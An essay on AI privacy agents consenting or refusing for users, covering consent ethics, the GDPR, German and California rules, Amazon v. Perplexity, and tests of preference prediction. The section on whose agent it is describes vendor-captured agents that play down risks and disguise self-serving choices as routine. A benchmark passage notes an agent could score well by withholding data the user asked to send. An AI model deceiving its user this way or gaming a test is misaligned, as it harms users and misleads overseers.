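The main argument against delegation is that consent is something a person does, and predicting that she would consent does not do it for her. Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg (2018), in *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent*, discuss consent as "morally transformative", meaning that it changes what one person may do to another. Cameron (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent*, quotes them explaining that it does so with respect to "a clearly defined action". For example, borrowing a neighbour's car with his consent is fine, but taking it without his consent is theft. If you take it without asking, you still don't have his consent, even if he would certainly have lent it to you. An agent that shares a user's location because it confidently predicts that the user would agree is doing much the same thing.

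Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg think automation may improve today's take-it-or-leave-it choices, whether software handles the notice or the consent. But they want a partnership between the parties, with "continual consent" that the user gives again as circumstances change. One reason is that AI systems find unforeseen connections and new uses for data, so there may be no clearly defined action to agree to when the user consents. Another is that connected devices collect data from people who have no direct relationship with the devices' operators and may never see a screen on which to agree.

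*Why AI Shouldn't Decide What We Share with AI* (Vrecar, 2026) takes a stricter position, based partly on the legal definition of consent. Vrecar calls it "an absolute no-go" to outsource our reasoning to AI when consent is at stake. In Vrecar's view, AI may explain a confusing policy, although it might invent things even then, but the person must make the decision.

The best reply is that people consent through others all the time. If the neighbour says, "My brother decides who borrows the car," then the brother's yes is valid, and predicting what the neighbour would want is how he does the job well. On this view, Ruth consents when she delegates. The reply works well for narrow instructions, such as "accept analytics cookies on news sites", but it is much weaker for "handle my privacy", which specifies hardly any action. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that one high-level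 task may set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services and other agents. Someone who approved the task will not have had most of those actions in mind.

An agent needs less authority to decline a request on Ruth's behalf than to accept one, because declining gives nobody a permission that only she could give. She may still lose something she wanted, but the agent has not made up her consent. This is an ethical reason to prefer agents that mostly refuse requests, as Pasquale and Carter have in mind.

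How much this matters depends on what consent is for, and experts disagree about that. Chiang and Cobb (2026), in *Do we have a shared understanding of consent?*, report early findings from interviews in which some experts saw its main purpose as autonomy and another saw it as safety and protection. Chiang and Cobb argue that if the purpose is autonomy, no substitute is acceptable, because making the decision is the whole point. If the purpose is protection, other ways of protecting people could replace consent and might even be preferable. Both views seem partly right, since autonomy fits John's job search and protection fits most cookie banners.

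### The comparison with medicine

Doctors and philosophers have debated a similar question: whether software should predict what patients would choose when they can't decide for themselves. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, distinguishes autonomy as sovereignty from autonomy as authenticity. Prediction doesn't support sovereignty, since it doesn't help the patient to be informed, weigh the options or express a decision, but it may support authenticity, which requires only that decisions be consistent with the patient's preferences.

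How a prediction is made may matter even to someone who cares mainly about authenticity. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* discusses the objection that a prediction should rest on information the patient would accept as relevant to how she forms her preferences. Software that uses information about the individual meets this standard better than software that relies on broad demographic variables. Likewise, a privacy agent that relies on Ruth's own earlier reasons would meet it better than one that groups her with similar users.

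Ruth's case is different, because these tools are for people whom nobody can ask. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states the usual principle that doctors should be guided by the wishes of an adult who has the capacity to decide. Ruth has that capacity and is merely busy. A defender of delegation can answer that she is able to consider any one request but not all of them, so something has to choose which ones reach her. That argument supports an agent that sorts requests more than it supports one that answers them.

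### Old preferences and lost skills

A profile also records what someone wanted when she made it. Carter discusses Liu and colleagues' 2016 study of an assistant that recommended phone permissions according to a user's profile. Users could change their profiles at any time, and the researchers prompted them to reconsider, but most left them unchanged. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that the profiles were accurate. Carter replies that the users could equally have been showing inertia, the tendency to stay with whatever is already set.

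One remedy is a profile that learns, but an agent that learned from Ruth's careless taps would gradually stop giving her the privacy she had asked for. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that a standing mandate and an adaptive profile together give an agent a lasting capacity to act on someone's behalf. Like Tang and colleagues, it would keep the permission check where the system can't learn to relax it. Carter suggests occasionally asking the user whether the profile still fits. These questions should come at unpredictable times so that they don't push the user towards a particular answer. Together, these measures would let the agent learn Ruth's tastes while leaving changes in its authority to her.

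People who stop making privacy decisions may also get worse at them. Andreotta and Lundgren (2024), in *Automated Informed Consent*, raise this concern about all three versions of automated consent they consider: rejecting everything, partial automation and full automation. Pasquale and Carter cite Nicholas Carr's account of people solving a logic puzzle, in which those who relied on software aids thought less strategically and understood the task less well afterwards. They add that technology can also support people as they learn.

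Ruth loses little if she forgets how to dismiss cookie banners, but she still needs some idea of where her data goes and why she might care. She needs it more under partial automation, because the agent handles the easy cases and leaves her the difficult ones. The easy cases might have given her practice for those. Good explanations could make up for some of the lost practice if she reads them.

Critics of delegation propose other remedies. Vrecar favours a standard browser interface that every website would have to follow. In a student project, eight of ten participants preferred a prototype of it to ordinary banners, but, as Vrecar acknowledges, all ten were men aged 18 to 30 and half had a background in computer science. *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, by Frischmann and Rajtmajer, would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person understands the important terms, using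 mechanisms like those in online training courses. Each consent would then mean more but take longer, so the approach could work only if companies asked far less often, which the extra work might encourage them to do.

### The Privacy Guardian Agent

Freiberger proposes a middle position, the Privacy Guardian Agent, which escalates only uncertain or risky cases to the user and lets the user review and override its other decisions. Freiberger reports no test of the proposal.

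The design emphasizes the agent's ability to recognize its own uncertainty. The agent would read a site's privacy policy, extract what happens to each type of data and for what purpose, and compare this with the user's profile. It would show the passages that support its interpretation and estimate its own reliability, for instance by checking whether repeated analyses agree. When it refers a decision to the user, it would explain what is uncertain and why that matters to her. It could also advise her to leave a site where even the minimum consent carries an unacceptable risk, and suggest an alternative.

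This answers part of the case against delegation. The user still gives consent herself when the agent finds the stakes high, and Freiberger wants the agent to count as decision support, not as a legal proxy. But the proposal doesn't settle which of the four standards the agent follows. The profile starts from the user's assessment of her own motivation and knowledge, and the agent may then refine it from her behaviour. The agent could start Ruth as a "Fundamentalist" because she describes herself that way, then gradually move her to "Unconcerned" because of how she taps. Yet its advice to leave a risky site sounds like a judgement about her interests.

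### Who decides what is routine

Whoever decides which choices are routine and which are risky also decides which ones Ruth gets to make. Accepting analytics cookies on news sites can be risky even though it sounds routine, because a record of which articles she reads could suggest an illness or a political opinion. Carter raises a related problem with designs that slow users down to make them think, which is that the designer chooses when to do this and may not choose the moments when reflection would help the user most.

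Requests that seem routine individually can also be serious when combined. Pasquale and Carter describe a banking app that offers a small one-time discount for permission to track its user's activity in other apps. Accepting may be sensible for her, but once enough customers accept, the bank can learn a great deal about all of their lives and may earn much more from this than it paid them. An agent that examines each request separately would miss this combined effect, as would Ruth.

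Some of these decisions may therefore have to be made collectively. Kyi and Berjon (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, argue for consent assemblies where people decide about data together, since one person's data often involves others and the harms are often communal. An assembly could set limits that no one could loosen in their own profile. Freiberger considers a similar role for data cooperatives but asks whose tolerance for risk would prevail when members disagree.

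Within such limits, the best defence of the middle position is to let the user's decisions define what is routine. The agent would bring her the first request of each kind, with an explanation, and automate later ones only if she says so. She would have to answer some questions at the start. The designer would also keep some power, because the results depend on how the agent groups requests into kinds. But Ruth can inspect a list of kinds and dispute it, which she can't do with a hidden risk score.

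### An override that nobody uses

If Ruth never opens the log, it is unclear what her right to reverse the agent's decisions is worth. One reply is that a right can matter without being used. Someone who never sacks her accountant is still the client, and the accountant may be more careful because he could lose her business. Software does not become more careful because Ruth could overrule it, though its maker might take more care if enough users overruled it.

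A better reply considers how Ruth came to delegate. Carter separates apathetic users from people who have thought about the matter and decided always to share, perhaps because they believe their data will help technological progress. The second group has made a commitment, and routinely acting on it is not a failure of autonomy. By the same reasoning, Ruth may remain in control even if she never overrides a decision, provided she chose the arrangement knowingly and would change it if it stopped suiting her.

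But a satisfied user and one who has given up look the same from outside, as they did in Liu and colleagues' study. Occasional check-ins could help tell them apart. The agent might show Ruth a few random past decisions and ask what she would have chosen before it explains its reasons, which could change her mind. If she disagrees with many of them, then she did not leave the agent's decisions in place because she approved of them. Even with check-ins, she would learn of a wrongful disclosure only after it had happened, so an unused override is a much poorer safeguard when the agent shares information than when it refuses to.

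### Whose agent it is

So far the agent has sincerely tried to serve Ruth. Pasquale and Carter doubt that this will be the normal case. If privacy agents begin to cut off the supply of data, companies that depend on it have a reason to build their own agents. These could accept generous terms, play down risks in their explanations, or collect data themselves on the pretext of needing it to explain a policy. App stores run by such companies could rank lenient agents above strict ones. Pasquale and Carter compare this with search engines, which at first clearly separated paid results from the rest and then blurred the distinction.

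Freiberger recognises the risk that vendors will capture the agent and suggests a transparent rationale as one guardrail. This helps against honest errors, but a captured agent would also write the rationale and select the cases that Ruth sees. It could appear conscientious by escalating a few trivial requests while filing the ones that profit the vendor under "routine". Ruth could still override its decisions, but she would see nothing that prompted her to do so.

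Pasquale and Carter suggest that governments could license agents after checking them for bias, or treat them as fiduciaries with a duty to advance their users' interests. The European Law Institute has suggested that suppliers disclose conflicts of interest before a consumer agrees to use an agent, but Pasquale and Carter note that people don't read disclosures, which was the original problem. They also suggest that Consumer Reports or privacy groups could offer independent agents, and that governments could build or subsidise them. Pasquale and Carter conclude that useful agents will probably not become widespread without government intervention, but they remain "cautiously optimistic" because the present arrangement is already so one-sided.

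Users may not choose well enough to protect themselves. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) notes that people care whether an agent acts in their interests, but that researchers know less about how people reason when the agent's provider has different interests from theirs. Better design does less to address this conflict of interest than to address the other objections to Freiberger's proposal, because the provider, which has the wrong incentives, would do the designing.

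### The profile as a privacy risk

To guard Ruth's privacy, the agent must know what she wants to hide. Her refusals may reveal more than the data they protect. For example, someone who shares her location with every restaurant except one has told the agent something about that restaurant. Freiberger warns that a profile combined with browsing context could reveal a user's values, concerns and online habits. Carter points out that advertisers could use a record of someone's personal values to influence her more effectively.

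Both would keep the profile on the user's own device. Carter regards the problem as a technical one that doesn't threaten the idea itself, but notes that local storage might take up too much space on a phone. Morel and Fischer-Hübner discuss federated learning, in which each device trains a model on its own data so that the raw records never leave it. An attacker may still be able to work out from the trained models whether a particular person's data was used in training. Designers therefore need further protection, such as differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to mask any one person's contribution.

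Freiberger also proposes that the agent keep only "aggregated preference patterns" and no detailed history. This conflicts with another part of the proposal, because Ruth can't review the reasons for a decision if the agent keeps no record of it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed log separate from the profile, encrypted on her device, and delete entries after a period she chooses. A shorter period leaves less for a thief or a controlling partner to find, but Ruth can't check as far back.

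## What the law requires when software consents for someone

European law supports one side of the dispute over whether an agent can consent for Ruth. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets an organisation use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, such as consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The person must express it through a statement or a clear affirmative action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. She must also be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as she gave it.

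Consent must also be explicit in some situations. Morel and Fischer-Hübner list three: the data is sensitive, such as health data; the organisation will use it for automated decisions about the person; or the data is going to a country without adequate safeguards. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says the person must then make an express statement of consent.

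These conditions don't apply to everything a privacy agent does. A restaurant that needs a phone number to hold a table can probably rely on its contract with the customer instead of her consent. Nobody asked John to consent to the email about his job search. The GDPR exempts people's purely personal use of data, but that exemption doesn't cover the company that runs his assistant. The rules on consent matter most for cookie banners, app requests and companies that want data for advertising or profiling.

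### Three designs under the GDPR

A recital in the GDPR accepts that people can consent by choosing technical settings, so a standing profile that answers every request isn't automatically ruled out. But the EDPB's guidelines say that browser settings used for consent should distinguish between purposes and name the organisations responsible for the data. Ruth's instruction to "accept analytics cookies on news sites" names no organisation, and she wrote it before she knew which sites she would visit or what they would do with her data.

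A pending case at the EU's Court of Justice shows how strict the requirement to name recipients may be. *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (Beckmann, 2026) reproduces the court's press release on the case. In 2021 the French broadcaster Canal+ had advertisements sent to about 3.9 million people, whose internet providers had obtained their consent to marketing by unnamed "partners". The French regulator fined Canal+ €600,000. In September 2026 Advocate General Spielmann, who advises the court, concluded that such consent is valid only if people know who the partners are, and that letting them unsubscribe at the first contact does not make up for the missing consent. The court has yet to rule and doesn't have to follow his opinion. If it does follow it, a profile that accepts requests from unknown companies is unlikely to produce valid consent.

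A profile can more safely repeat an answer that Ruth has already given. If she reads her newspaper's request, accepts its measurement cookies and asks the agent to give the same answer on later visits, the agent is only repeating her decision. It should ask her again if the newspaper adds a purpose for the data or a recipient.

An agent that asks Ruth only when it is uncertain still accepts the easy requests by itself, and for those she has performed no affirmative action. Better predictions don't solve this, because "unambiguous" describes how clearly she has expressed her wishes, and an agent that predicts with 99.9% confidence that she would agree has still received no expression of them. Freiberger's description of the Privacy Guardian Agent as decision support therefore matters legally, because it fits the cases the agent hands back to the user much better than the consents it gives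 alone.

Holding the data in escrow while the user has time to object does not solve the problem either. Morel and Fischer-Hübner conclude that this is an opt-out and so not valid consent under the GDPR. The delay would protect Ruth if she checked in time, but if she didn't, her silence would still not count as consent.

When a data flow needs consent, the GDPR in effect removes the upper of the two cost-based thresholds, the one above which the agent would share without asking. The agent may still refuse when approval is unlikely enough, but it has to ask about everything else. The extra questions encourage people to tap without thinking. Such a tap may count as the required affirmative action, but it is then doubtful that the person was informed.

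An agent that only refuses avoids these problems. Ruth has not consented until she does something, so when the agent answers "no", it removes the banner without changing her legal position.

### Why automatic refusal is easier

Morel and Fischer-Hübner classify privacy decisions by type and by how much of each decision the software automates. In a manual decision, the user acts on her own initiative or answers a fixed request. In a semi-automated decision, the software asks a question or makes a recommendation in context, but nothing happens until she responds. In a fully automated decision, the software acts for her.

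| Decision | Manual | Semi-automated | Fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | a phone asks when the user installs an app | an assistant recommends a setting | software infers and grants permissions; risky without the user's involvement |
| Preference | the user sets a "Do Not Track" signal | software offers to update her preferences after an unusual choice | software changes them; loosening them may conflict with privacy by default |
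| Consent | the user completes a consent form | software asks again when a purpose changes | software accepts for her; generally not valid consent |
| Rejection | the user switches on an opt-out signal | a site simplifies its opt-out choices | software refuses or withdraws consent; can be lawful |

Their example of semi-automated consent is a viewer who has let a service profile her television habits to recommend programmes. The service now wants to add her interest in adult films to the profile and use it to recommend events. Because this could reveal her sexual preferences, the service asks for her explicit consent. An agent could watch for such changes and alert her to them, which would be more useful than answering the original form.

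Existing browser tools show that a small difference in design can determine whether automation is lawful. The extension "I don't care about cookies" accepts banners automatically. Firefox's banner handling could refuse where possible and accept if it found no other option, but Morel and Fischer-Hübner find that accepting in this way isn't valid consent. A later setting avoids the problem by only refusing. As they describe it, when the extension Consent-O-Matic can't handle a banner, it leaves the banner on the screen for the user to decide. This is a better fallback than accepting automatically, although it is more annoying for the user.

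The GDPR also gives people a right to object to some uses of their data that don't rest on consent, and it expressly lets them object by automated means. This is simplest for direct marketing, which an organisation must stop when the person objects. If the organisation relies on its legitimate interests or a public task, the person needs grounds relating to their particular situation, and the organisation may argue that it has stronger ones. A generic signal can hardly convey such personal grounds, so automated objection is of limited use in these cases.

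A refusal can also be wrong. Morel and Fischer-Hübner note that no software predicts people's decisions perfectly, so automated decisions need to be transparent and easy to correct. They also argue that the user should first switch on any fully automated feature herself, since the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. Withdrawing consent that Ruth gave deliberately is different from refusing a new request. As a safer option, they suggest that software could propose a withdrawal when it detects a risk and let her decide.

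### Tool or representative

When an agent goes beyond what its user wanted, the law has to decide whose act it was. It can treat the agent as a tool, like a pen or browser, so that whatever the agent does counts as the user's act. Or it can treat the agent as something like a representative, whose acts bind the user only within the authority she has given it.

In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025) applies the rules for human representatives to AI agents in Europe, although an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't be a party to anything or be sued. Under these rules, the user is bound if the agent acts within its mandate, but generally not if it exceeds that mandate. An exception called apparent authority may protect a third party who reasonably believed that the agent had permission.

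Suppose Ruth tells her agent to renew a subscription for up to €100 and it signs her up for €300. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the seller can hold her to the contract, and she must seek compensation from the agent's provider. If the law treats the agent more like a representative, the seller may be unable to enforce the contract unless it can rely on apparent authority. According to Rida, claims over the mistake then move to the provider, either under its contract with the user or, where there is damage, under product liability law. In the EU, that law now expressly covers software.

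Consent to the use of data doesn't fit either answer very well. The GDPR requires the organisation relying on consent to show that the person consented. If the agent accepts advertising trackers that Ruth never wanted, the site may therefore bear the legal risk even though the agent made the mistake. Canal+ was in a similar position because it relied on consents that other companies had collected. But a site usually can't tell an agent's click from Ruth's, and the invalid consent will probably go unnoticed unless she or a regulator complains.

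Deciding who bears the loss also helps less when someone loses privacy than when they lose money. A court can cancel a subscription and order a refund, but John could at best claim compensation from his assistant's provider.

Rida sees a partial remedy in the EU's digital identity wallet, which can hold electronic attestations that other parties can check. An attestation could state that an agent may spend up to €100 for its user. A similar one might allow Ruth's agent to give her phone number to restaurants, for bookings only, until the end of the year. The restaurant could then check what the agent may do, and Ruth would have a precise document to revoke. The attestation would not show that she understood a request that arrived after she signed the document.

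### Amazon v. Perplexity

A US lawsuit has tested whether a user's permission is enough for an agent to enter her account on another company's website. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in user. Amazon tried to block the assistant, sent Perplexity a letter telling it to stop, and sued in November 2025 under a California anti-hacking law and the main federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

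Amazon won at first. In an order of 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had entered Amazon's systems without authorisation after receiving the letter, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which Facebook users had let a company into their accounts but Facebook had told the company to stay out. By that reasoning, Ruth's permission does not help if the platform objects. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit suspended the order about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

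According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the hearing that the case could be seen as one in which "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers. He added that much depended on the proper analogy. On 4 August the court chose a different analogy and lifted the order, holding that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity, rather than the user with the assistant's help, had accessed its computers. The opinion describes the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

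That conclusion depended on how Comet works, which WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out in steps:

1. The browser on the user's computer fetches a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for what to do on the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

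Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. WSGR Data Advisor concludes from this that companies should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use. An agent that logs in from its provider's servers might therefore get a different result, even if the user gave the same permission, and few users could tell which kind of agent they have.

The ruling also covers only "access" under these laws. The court left open claims based on negligence or other wrongs, and in a footnote it preserved Amazon's ability to regulate access through its terms of service for users. So the user's permission defeated the hacking claim against Perplexity at this stage, but it didn't give the agent a right to enter Amazon over the company's objection. Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments alongside McCarthy, asks where this leaves users, who may be the ones breaching Amazon's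 terms if the agent is their tool. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose users to criminal liability.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest bid, leaving the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint of 21 September accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). This could matter because the ruling relied heavily on the technical details. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and showed its users a notice that an unauthorised agent violated terms they had agreed to.

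### Germany's consent management services

Since 1 April 2025, Germany has had rules for software that stores and sends people's answers to cookie requests, set out in the *Verordnung über Dienste zur Einwilligungsverwaltung nach dem Telekommunikation-Digitale-Dienste-Datenschutz-Gesetz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025). A service that meets certain requirements can apply to the federal data protection commissioner for recognition. The rules cover consent to storing or reading information on a user's device, not every consent under the GDPR.

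The user decides whether to consent when she first visits a site. The service stores her decision and sends it to the site on later visits. If the site asks for a consent that the service doesn't yet manage, she has to decide again. A recognised service is therefore closer to a record of her decisions than to an agent that predicts what she would want.

It may manage a consent only if the site has told her beforehand:

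- who will store or read the information
- what information is involved
- for which purposes
- for how long
- that she can withdraw, and that withdrawing does not make earlier access unlawful

The service must keep the information behind each consent where the user can easily find it. She must be able to see every setting at any time, with its date and time and what the site told her, and change or withdraw it. This gives her a strong right of review, though the record does not include an agent's reasons for its choice.

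The ordinance also requires the service to wait at least a year before asking her to review her settings, unless she chooses otherwise. That is a sensible guard against habituation, but a year is a long time if she has changed her mind and forgotten what she accepted.

Several requirements guard against an agent serving someone other than its user. The provider must have no financial interest in whether users consent and must be independent of companies that have one. It may use their data only to manage consent. Users can move their settings to another recognised service, which must be able to collect them free of charge. A provider that loses its independence can lose its recognition. These rules address Pasquale and Carter's fear that data-hungry companies will build lenient agents more concretely than most proposals do, at least for services that seek recognition.

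Websites, however, can ignore the system, because integrating a recognised service is voluntary. A participating site may still ask for consent from a user who has refused it, as long as it points out her stored settings when it asks. The consumer federation vzbv warned against "cherry-picking" in *Kein Rosinenpicken beim Einsatz von Einwilligungsverwaltungsdiensten* (2024) and saw few incentives for either users or companies to take part. Lower Saxony's data protection authority said in a press release, *Verabschiedete Einwilligungsverwaltungsverordnung verfehlt ihr eigentliches Ziel* (2024), that the ordinance misses its real aim.

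The first recognised service, a browser extension called Consenter, has run into this problem. heise online's *Against the flood of cookie banners* reports that ordinary banner systems hardly ever act on its signals voluntarily, so its makers had to build their own banner for websites. The extension therefore benefits users only on sites that install that banner. The public launch was planned for 26 January 2026.

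### The EU's proposed signals

The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would make some preference signals binding. Websites would have to let people consent, refuse and object to direct marketing in a machine-readable form, and respect those choices. Makers of browsers, except smaller companies, would have to provide a way to send these signals. The obligations would start after transition periods of two years for websites and four for browsers.

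The proposal keeps the conditions for consent. A signal could convey consent only if that consent met them, so "accept everything" would fail for the same reasons as a broad profile. A signal to "refuse everything" would not have to meet these conditions. If the signals become law in this form, an agent that only refuses will gain the most, because it will no longer have to find the right button on each site.

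When users decide for themselves, the proposal would require a way to refuse with one click. Sites could still ask for consent, but after a refusal they could not ask again for the same purpose for at least six months, which would stop them from wearing people down by asking at every visit. The proposal has no equivalent of the German duty to keep a dated record that the user can inspect, so a user's right to review past choices would depend more on the browser.

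The proposal also exempts media companies from the duty to follow the signals. Ruth's agent might then save her from answering banners on shopping sites but not on news sites.

These rules were still under negotiation in autumn 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Neues Bündnis will das Ende der Cookie-Banner einläuten*, describes fierce opposition from the advertising industry and support from a new coalition called "Kill the Cookie Banner". In October the member states wanted to let sites ask again after four months, according to Dobler (2026), in *Cookie-Banner*. That would let a site ask three times a year instead of twice if someone keeps refusing.

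### California's agents and opt-out signals

By contrast, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) generally lets a business sell an adult's data, or share it for targeted advertising, until the person objects. An agent can therefore do much of its work by objecting on the person's behalf, and the law provides two ways to do this.

The first is an authorised agent, a person or business that a consumer permits to act for her. It can ask a company to disclose, correct or delete her data, or to stop selling it. A company that offers software could therefore qualify as an agent, but the software itself could not. For an opt-out, the consumer must give signed written permission. For requests to see, correct or delete data, the company may also ask her to verify her identity or confirm that she authorised the agent. She therefore consents by signing, and sometimes by confirming afterwards, and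 the agent can then send requests to many companies. It may not use her data for unrelated purposes.

This comes closer to recognizing a representative than anything in the GDPR's rules on consent, but it covers requests and refusals rather than consent. When the CCPA requires consent, its definition allows only a few others to give it on a person's behalf, such as a legal guardian or someone with power of attorney. The definition also excludes acceptance of broad terms of use. California and Europe have different defaults, but both make it much easier to refuse through an intermediary than to consent through one.

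The second way is an opt-out preference signal, such as Global Privacy Control, which a browser sends to every site the user visits. Morel and Fischer-Hübner note that this signal is enforceable under the CCPA but can't express consent under the GDPR. The CCPA requires businesses to treat it as a valid request to stop selling or sharing the user's data. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by California's attorney general, including that it had ignored such signals.

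The user decides when she turns the signal on, and does not have to decide again at each site. The provider must make clear what the signal does. If the signal conflicts with a choice she has made with a particular business, the business must generally honour the signal, but may tell her about the conflict and let her consent to the sale. This lets her make an exception for one company without turning the signal off everywhere. Since January 2026, businesses have also had to give people a way to confirm that their opt-out has gone through.

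Many people have never had a browser that offers the signal. The California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require browsers to include a setting that sends it from 1 January 2027. The setting must be easy to find and configure, but browsers don't have to turn it on, so that step is left to the user. After that, software can refuse for her on every site, which is probably the closest thing to a lawful, fully automated privacy agent at scale.

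### What regulators expect of agents

In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents more broadly. It is an early analysis, not formal guidance, so it creates no new consent point or override. Its main message is that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they develop, deploy or integrate agents, so a company can't blame the software for a disclosure merely because nobody there chose to make it.

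The ICO identifies several ways agents strain the existing rules. Companies may define an agent's purposes very broadly so that it can handle open-ended tasks, and the agent may then use more data than the task needs. John's assistant had this problem. An agent may also infer sensitive facts that nobody meant it to handle. When several companies supply parts of the system, it can be hard to establish which is responsible for what.

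Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation that makes a significant decision about someone without meaningful human involvement must tell them about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. These rights would help someone whom a lender's software had turned down. They fit Ruth's agent less well, because most of its decisions concern one small disclosure and may not count as significant. If the agent gives a weather app her location, she will usually have to rely on the controls the agent's provider chose to build and on the ordinary rules about using her data.

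## Tests of whether agents can predict people's choices

A privacy agent has to estimate how likely its user is to approve a request, and researchers can check these estimates against decisions people have already made. They collect many answers from each participant, give the agent some of them and have it predict the rest. In some tests, the agent may escalate a request to the person. Researchers then report its accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the person's answers, and its coverage, the share of requests it decides itself.

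The hidden answers that agents are scored against have to come from people. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) criticises tests in which a language model supplies the correct answers, because they measure an agent's agreement with that model. In one such test, a user asks her assistant to email a fertility clinic "with the details they need for our consultation". GPT-5.5, run with the test's own labelling script, marked the dates she was free, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive, so an agent could score well on this task by leaving out what she had told it to send.

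### Training an imaginary assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. A website presented the exercise to them as training a futuristic personal assistant. Participants read tasks such as booking a flight or retrieving tax details, and decided whether the assistant could share particular data with the tools it used. The tasks covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. In 5 of each participant's 20 permission questions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need, and participants were warned to watch for this.

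For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers:

- yes, always share
- yes, but ask me next time
- no, but ask me next time
- no, never share

"Always share" and "never share" are standing permissions. The other two answers settle the present request and leave the next one to the person.

Wu and colleagues then built a predictor that combined a language model with collaborative filtering, a method shops and film services use for recommendations. Collaborative filtering found participants with similar patterns of answers and predicted from what they had chosen. The language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, predicted an answer and gave a confidence score, using a participant's past decisions, some demographic details and what the participant had said about AI and privacy. It also received the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering as extra examples. If people who answered like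 Ruth had mostly kept their Social Security number from a tax tool, for instance, the model would receive "deny" for that request alongside Ruth's own decisions.

The researchers tested the predictor by splitting the questions into five groups and predicting the answers in each group from those in the other four. Combining a language model with collaborative filtering correctly predicted 85.1% of the hidden answers, slightly more than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). The combined predictor wrongly predicted approval in 15.2% of the cases where participants had refused to share, and refusal in 14.8% of the cases where they had approved.

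### How good is 85%?

Participants approved 5,244 of the 7,563 requests in the test, so an agent that always shared would have scored 69.3%. Wu and colleagues' predictor scored lower, at 66.9%, when it did not have a participant's past decisions.

But the agent that always shares is wrong every time the person would refuse, whereas the predictor without history was wrong in 30.6% of those cases. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it counts wrongful refusal and wrongful sharing as equally bad, so it can't establish on its own that always sharing is the better policy. The last column of the table applies the penalties from the earlier restaurant example to these error rates: 10 for wrongful sharing, 2 for wrongful refusal and 0.5 for a question.

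| Policy | Accuracy | Refusals turned into sharing | Approvals turned into refusal | Average loss per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 100% | 0% | 3.07 |
| Always refuse | 30.7% | 0% | 100% | 1.39 |
| Predict without history | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% | 1.41 |
| Predict from 1–4 past tasks | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% | 1.07 |
| Predict from full history | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 0.67 |
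| Ask a careful person every time | – | – | – | 0.50 |

The predictor does much better with a few of the person's past decisions. Without any, it does about as well as an agent that refuses everything. Even with the full history, it does worse under these penalties than an agent that always asks. The penalties are invented, and the last row assumes the person reads every prompt. If the penalty for a question were 1 instead of 0.5, the predictor would do better than the agent that always asks. Still, if a mistaken disclosure is five times as bad as a mistaken refusal, 85% accuracy doesn't by itself justify leaving every decision to the agent.

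The choice of which answers to test matters even more. Wu and colleagues kept only "always share" and "never share", since only those give an assistant a rule to apply. On average, participants chose "always share" 33.8% of the time and "never share" 10.7% of the time. The other 55.5% of the time, they asked to be consulted next time. The test also excluded participants who had given one of the two standing answers in fewer than five tasks, which left 181 people. It therefore left out those who most wanted to keep deciding for themselves. It probably also left out many of the harder cases, since someone who picks "always" or "never" tends to have a firm view.

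A recorded answer can also be a mistake. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. An agent that copied all of those answers would have perfect accuracy but would keep disclosing data unnecessarily.

### Deciding fewer requests

An agent can make fewer mistakes by deciding only the requests it is sure about. When Wu and colleagues had the combined predictor act only if its confidence score was high, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it decided only 25.9% of the requests. Of the 7,563 requests, the agent would decide about 1,960, get roughly 110 of those wrong, and leave the other 5,600 to the person.

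The confidence score helps separate easy requests from hard ones, but the agent would still hand back many requests that it would have judged correctly. If it had decided the other 5,600 as well, it would have been right about 82% of the time.

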